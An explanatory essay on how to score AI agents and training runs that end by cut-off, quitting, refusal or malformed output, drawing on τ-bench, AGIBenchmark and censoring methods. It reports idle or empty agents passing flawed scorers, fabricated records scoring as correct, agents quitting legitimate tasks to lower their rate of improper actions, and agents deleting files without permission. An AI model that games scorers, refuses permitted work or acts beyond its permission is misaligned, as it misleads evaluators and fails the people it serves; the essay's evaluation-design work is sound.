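Leaving out cut-off runs is fair only if they would have succeeded about as often as the runs that finished. To test this, a designer can save a random sample of cut-off runs, let them continue under a much higher limit, and compare their success rate with that of finished runs on the same tasks. The tasks need to match because hard ones take longer. Runs that also reach the higher limit count as failures.

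In the first version of the 100-response example, 75% of finished responses were right. Suppose the designer resumes 200 cut-off responses from a large batch with the same proportions, and 60 turn out right. That is 30%, with a margin of error of about six points. The estimated accuracy without the limit is then 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 30% = 66%. Leaving out the cut-off responses gives 75%, which is too high because it omits many failures, and scoring them all as wrong gives 60%, which is too low.

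The comparison is most useful when repeated during training. If more runs hit the limit and fewer of them succeed when resumed, more failures are going unseen because the limit cuts those runs off first. If resumed runs succeed as often as runs that finished within the limit, the limit is probably too short.

The 24.3% figure from *SWE-Master* is close to such a test, although the researchers checked the code as it stood and didn't let the agent continue. The average reward early in training was about 0.35, which implies that roughly 40% of finished runs succeeded. Cut-off runs therefore did worse than finished ones, but their success rate was far above zero. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites a similar check on ESPO, a method that stops some runs early and scores them as failures. ESPO's reported rate of stopping runs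 that would have succeeded was 2.7%, so its assumption of failure was usually right.

A designer could also use resumed runs in training. Giving every cut-off response a reward of 0.30, the average success rate in the example, would resemble bootstrapping, but a response heading for a wrong answer would still gain by running until the limit. A safer method would be to resume one in five cut-off runs at random, reward each according to its own result and count it five times in the update. Leaving out the other four would not introduce bias, because they would be chosen at random. This method would take more computing time and make the updates noisier.

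## Scoring AI agents whose runs end in different ways

τ-bench is a benchmark, or standard test, in which AI agents handle customer-service requests by looking up and changing records. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should recognise this and refuse, but the benchmark counts a run on these tasks as a success if the records are unchanged at the end. An agent that does nothing also leaves them unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning only empty responses scored 38%, which beat the 35% of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

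On *TAU-bench Airline*, a Princeton leaderboard, 13 of the 26 results for agents built on models released in 2025 are also below 38%. These agents aren't necessarily less useful than one that does nothing, since some of the requests they complete require action. They probably lose points by making changes on the impossible tasks, which an idle agent passes.

People have since repaired much of the benchmark, but it isn't clear whether they fixed this fault. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. It lists faults in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and travel dates in the past, but doesn't list success for an idle agent among them. *𝜏³-Bench*, a March 2026 announcement by Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, describes corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks and tighter scoring criteria, but doesn't report how an agent that does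 nothing would score.

### Running an agent that does nothing

An idle agent costs almost nothing to run, and its score is the share of a benchmark that an agent can pass without doing any work. That share can vary widely even within one benchmark. Zhu, Jin and colleagues report that only 6% of τ-bench's retail tasks are deliberately impossible. An idle agent should therefore pass a much smaller share of the retail tasks than of the airline tasks.

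Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. Agents in this benchmark collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scorer checked the form of a submission but never compared its records with the correct ones. An empty data file with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones.

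Testing with one idle agent isn't enough, because an agent can contribute nothing in several ways. It can stop at once, return an empty answer, wait until the limit, or announce success without having done anything. The empty answer needs its own check. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that in WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the language model judging the replies accepted an empty one on tasks with no valid answer.

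*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and sorts them into real failures, scoring errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence. This is a good way to find correct work that a benchmark marked wrong, but it won't reveal idle runs that passed, because those were scored as successes.

Some benchmarks build the baseline into the score. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents must label a large set of items before their budget runs out, and the software replaces each missing label with an uninformative one, such as a random guess. It then rescales the result as

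(score − baseline) / (maximum − baseline),

where the baseline is the score from uninformative labels alone. An agent that delivers nothing therefore gets about 0.

On τ-bench's airline tasks, the same formula would lower the leaderboard's top score from 56% to (56 − 38)/(100 − 38), or 29%, and GPT-4o's from 35% to −5%. But rescaling doesn't distinguish an agent that correctly refused every impossible request from one that never replied. Reporting results for possible and impossible tasks separately is more informative, if the scorer can recognise a refusal.

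### Deciding in advance how each ending counts

Evaluators should list the ways a run can end and fix how each will count before the first run. Once the results are in, almost any rule will favour some agent. A reasonable set of rules for a success rate is:

| Ending | How it counts |
|---|---|
| Finished | Score the result |
| Declined, with a reason | Success on tasks marked in advance as ones to decline, otherwise failure |
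| Quit without a result or a valid reason | Failure |
| Cut off by a limit | Failure if users will face the same limit, otherwise resume a sample |
| Malformed output that ends the run | Failure |
| Infrastructure fault | Rerun once, keeping both records |

Evaluators should then publish how many runs ended in each way, for each agent.

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used rules much like these to test 15 openly available models on 24 office, travel and programming tasks. Each model attempted the tasks under several conditions, for a total of 1,080 runs. A fixed rule gave every run exactly one recorded reason for ending. Runs that ended because of the model's behaviour, including those that used up their budget, stayed in every denominator. A run could be repeated only if it ended because of an infrastructure fault, such as a server error, and then only once, with the same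 random seed. If the rerun also failed, the results would show a lower bound that counted the run as a failure and an upper bound that counted it as a success, but no run needed this.

| How the run ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent submitted its work | 823 |
| The agent replied with text and took no action | 165 |
| The software detected that the agent was repeating itself | 35 |
| The run reached its output limit | 23 |
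| A single reply reached its limit before any action | 12 |
| The run reached its limit on model requests | 11 |
| The server could not read the agent's action | 11 |

Almost all the text-only endings came from the four models with the lowest scores. One of them, NVIDIA's small Nemotron 3 Nano, ended 64 of its 72 runs this way. In 60 of those, the text was an attempted tool call in a format that the server software didn't recognise. The model completed none of the 24 tasks, and the formatting problem would not be apparent from that score alone. Counting these runs as failures is right for anyone who plans to use the model with that software, but it is a poor measure of what the model could do with a compatible server.

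The software around a model can change scores substantially on other benchmarks too. *The Double Measurement Confound* compares four τ-bench setups, and switching between them moved the same model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching also changed how the models ranked, so evaluators should name the setup alongside the score.

Instructions can also cause runs to end badly. *Harness as a Language* (2026) examines AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. Its standard prompt included instructions for declaring a task failed. Some agents wrote that command into their code as a fallback and triggered it before doing any substantial work, which caused about 1% of tasks to fail. A bigger problem was that the prompt was unclear about when to submit no answer. In 14.9% of tasks, the agent did the work correctly but failed because it submitted a report. With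 a clearer description, this happened in only one of 1,251 runs.

### Why the success rate needs its denominator

Leaving unfinished runs out of an average is the same mistake as leaving patients who died out of a readmission rate. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives no score to runs that don't submit an answer within their budget. An agent can therefore raise its average by not finishing the hard tasks, as a model in training can when cut-off responses are left out. The paper records whether each finished run clearly beats a trivial score, which helps catch empty attempts, but readers also need to know how many runs finished.

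*AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control how long they work, accounts more fully for its 1,991 runs. The benchmark's own grader scored 1,911 of them, and another 56 received a score of 0 because they left nothing to grade. The remaining 24 have no score, but they are too few to change the overall average much.

A success rate doesn't show how an agent fails, even when it counts every run. *Back to Basics* (2026) trained a web agent on short exercises and then gave it whole tasks from WebArena-Lite, where it usually stopped too soon, after a median of eight steps. Training on the same exercises without the final "done" step produced an agent that ran to its 40-action limit in 96% of attempts. The first agent succeeded in 20.3% of attempts and the second in 22.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a failed run, the first agent would give users a quick wrong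 answer, while the second would keep them waiting and then give them nothing. The experiment also showed that early stopping wasn't the main obstacle, since removing it barely changed the success rate.

### Which stops count as censoring

Some evaluations ask an agent to forecast, at every step, the probability that it will eventually succeed. These forecasts are useful for deciding when a person should take over, but a cut-off run has no outcome to check them against. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, treat such runs as censored, which requires two assumptions:

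- For a given task, the timing of the stop is unrelated to when the run would have ended by itself.
- Given everything the agent did before the stop, the stop itself adds no information about whether the run would have succeeded.

A fixed limit of 30 steps satisfies both assumptions, because the evaluators choose it before the run begins. Ending a run at a malformed output breaks them, because the agent produces that output and is probably more likely to do so when it has lost track of its task. So does using a monitor that halts runs because they are going badly.

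Cut-off runs can differ from finished ones even when the censoring is valid. Raghu and colleagues tested an agent on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Of 500 runs, 163 finished, 145 reached the step limit and 192 ended in malformed output. The finished runs took 9.9 steps on average and the cut-off runs took 30, so judging forecasts only on finished runs would leave out many of the harder tasks.

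To score a forecast F, they use ln F if the run succeeds and ln(1 − F) if it fails, so scores closer to zero are better. For a cut-off run, the score is an average of the two:

q × ln F + (1 − q) × ln(1 − F),

where q is the probability that the run would have succeeded from that point. Evaluators can estimate q by resuming the run many times. Without such an estimate, Raghu and colleagues set q to 0, which treats every cut-off run as a failure.

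This shortcut favours low forecasts. Suppose q is 30%. A forecast of 40% should score −0.63 but gets −0.51, while a forecast of 80% should score −1.19 but gets −1.61. The shortcut therefore rewards an agent for forecasting whether it will finish in time and succeed, instead of whether it would eventually succeed.

On WebShop, the agent's average score was −0.816 on finished runs alone and −0.657 with the cut-off runs included. Raghu and colleagues point out that the higher score comes from the scoring method, not from a better agent. Most of the agent's forecasts were low, so it lost few points when the cut-off runs were assumed to be failures.

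They excluded the 192 malformed runs, which avoids a false assumption but discards 38% of the data. Whether the exclusion is necessary depends on the question. If the forecast is about whether the agent, as built, will complete the task, a malformed output that ends the run is an observed failure, and evaluators can score the earlier forecasts against it. The outcome is missing only if the question is what would have happened had the software let the run continue after the error.

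The same distinction explains why *AGIBenchmark* counts an exhausted budget as a failure while Raghu and colleagues treat a step limit as censoring. *AGIBenchmark* measures success within the budget, while Raghu and colleagues want to know whether a run would eventually succeed.

### When agents give up

The share of agents that give in by the end of a run doesn't show whether they gave in immediately or after many steps. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) studied the timing with a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim 1 point and end the run, or wait. Waiting to the end earned 2 points.

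Bogdanov and colleagues ran 84,540 trials on eight models, under 64 combinations of conditions. The prompt could give the agent an age (child, adult, senior or none) and a degree of craving (strong, mild, neutral or none). Some agents could see what others had chosen, and some had to question themselves before deciding. They plotted Kaplan-Meier curves of the share of agents still waiting, and used a logistic regression to estimate the odds of claiming at each step among agents that were still waiting.

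Agents claimed early in 14,025 runs, or 16.6%. The paper gives 17.6%, which may be an average across conditions. About 6% of all runs ended at the first step, and these made up more than a third of early claims. The odds of claiming at a given step were 8.65 times as high for a child persona as for an adult one, and 5.60 times as high for a senior as for an adult. Mandatory self-questioning raised the odds by 10%, and seeing other agents' choices made no detectable difference.

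The models also gave up at different times. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly constant hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 tended to claim at the start, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second period of risk late in the run. An evaluator who stopped the test after five steps would have missed that second period.

The method is more useful than these numbers, which are a poor guide to current agents because the models are old and the task is artificial. An early claim also isn't always a failure of consistency, since an agent playing a hungry child may be following its instructions when it eats the marshmallow.

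Kaplan-Meier works here because agents could end a run early in only one way and the evaluators fixed the 20-step limit in advance. If agents can also quit or crash, evaluators should instead estimate the cumulative incidence of each ending, as with readmission and death.

### Comparing an agent that continues with one that quits

Suppose evaluators give two agents the same 200 tasks and count improper actions, such as deleting files without permission. Agent A works on every task and acts improperly in 20. Agent B quits 100 tasks at the start and acts improperly in 12 of the other 100.

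| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Quit at the start | 0 | 100 |
| Acted improperly | 20 | 12 |
| Continued without acting improperly | 180 | 88 |
| Improper actions, all runs | 20/200 = 10% | 12/200 = 6% |
| Improper actions, continued runs | 20/200 = 10% | 12/100 = 12% |

B is safer by the first rate and less safe by the second. Both rates are correct, but neither is enough to choose between the agents.

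If someone used B as it is, it would act improperly on 6% of tasks, but this rate is low partly because B does only half the work. An agent that quit every task would score 0%. *AGIBenchmark* reports a similar real case, in which Nemotron 3 Nano completed none of the 24 ordinary tasks but also broke none of the rules about how to carry them out, because it rarely did anything that could break them.

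The people who assigned the 100 abandoned tasks still need them done. If they passed those tasks to A, and A acted improperly in 10% of them, the total would be 12 + 10 = 22 improper runs in 200, or 11%. Using B first would then be slightly worse than using A for everything.

The 12% has a different fault, because B chose which runs to include. The 100 tasks it continued may be more or less dangerous than the 100 it quit. Since both agents faced the same tasks, evaluators can check how A did on each group. Two possible results, both consistent with A's total of 20, lead to opposite conclusions:

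| | Tasks B continued | Tasks B quit |
|---|---|---|
| B's improper runs | 12/100 | – |
| A's improper runs, first possibility | 16/100 | 4/100 |
| A's improper runs, second possibility | 4/100 | 16/100 |

In the first case, most of the tasks B quit were harmless, and B behaved better than A on the dangerous ones. In the second, B avoided the dangerous tasks and still acted improperly three times as often as A on the safer ones. *AGIBenchmark* avoids a similar problem. It planned an ambiguous tool reply in 360 runs, but in 50 of them the agent never reached that reply. It kept all 360 in the main comparison, because using only the runs that reached the reply would have meant comparing a different, self-selected group for each model.

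Comparing the agents on the tasks that both continued is fairer than comparing 10% with 12%, but it leaves out the quits, much as a comparison of always-survivors leaves out the patients a treatment saves. Evaluators could also rerun some of the abandoned tasks in a safe simulation with no option to quit. This would show what B does when it can't leave, which matters if users will insist that it continue, but not necessarily what B would do if it chose to continue.

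The sample would also be too small to rank A and B even if no run had ended in a quit. If the runs are independent, the four-point difference in the overall rate has a 95% margin of error of about five points, and the two-point difference among continued runs has a margin of nearly eight.

### When stopping is the right act

B may have had good reasons to quit. If a task requires deleting someone else's files, an agent should stop, and scoring every exit as a failure would train or select agents that continue anyway. But counting every exit as safe recreates the problem of the idle agent that scored 38%. Counts of endings can't distinguish a justified refusal from an unjustified one, because both are recorded as exits.

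Evaluators can settle it by labelling, before any agent runs, the tasks where stopping is correct. Suppose experts mark 20 of the 200 tasks as impossible to complete without an improper action, and A and B act improperly only on those. A went ahead with all 20. B went ahead with 12 and quit the other eight, so its remaining 92 quits were on tasks it should have finished. The table adds agent C and an idle agent.

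| Agent | Quit when it should stop | Quit when it should finish | Improper, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0/20 | 0/180 | 10% |
| B | 8/20 (40%) | 92/180 (51%) | 6% |
| C | 8/20 (40%) | 2/180 (1%) | 6% |
| Does nothing | 20/20 (100%) | 180/180 (100%) | 0% |

B quit a larger share of the legitimate tasks than of the ones it should have stopped, so its lower rate of improper actions isn't evidence of good judgement. C acted improperly just as rarely and still attempted nearly all the legitimate work. If B had instead quit all 20 marked tasks and few others, the labels would have shown that the objection was right.

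τ-bench already had labelled cases, since its designers knew which requests were impossible. What it lacked was a check that could distinguish refusal from silence. The scorer could require the agent to tell the customer that the fare doesn't allow changes. The designers could also pair each impossible request with a nearly identical possible one, such as the same change to a flexible ticket, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An idle agent would then score 0%, and so would one that approves everything. The two small test tasks in which an agent should stop in one and continue in the other work in the same way.

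With 20 tasks on which the agent should stop, B's 40% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Reducing that to ten points would take about 90 such tasks. Evaluators can separately report tasks where experts disagree about whether the agent should stop, instead of forcing a label. They should also record when the agent stopped, because an agent that deletes the files and then declines to continue has stopped too late.
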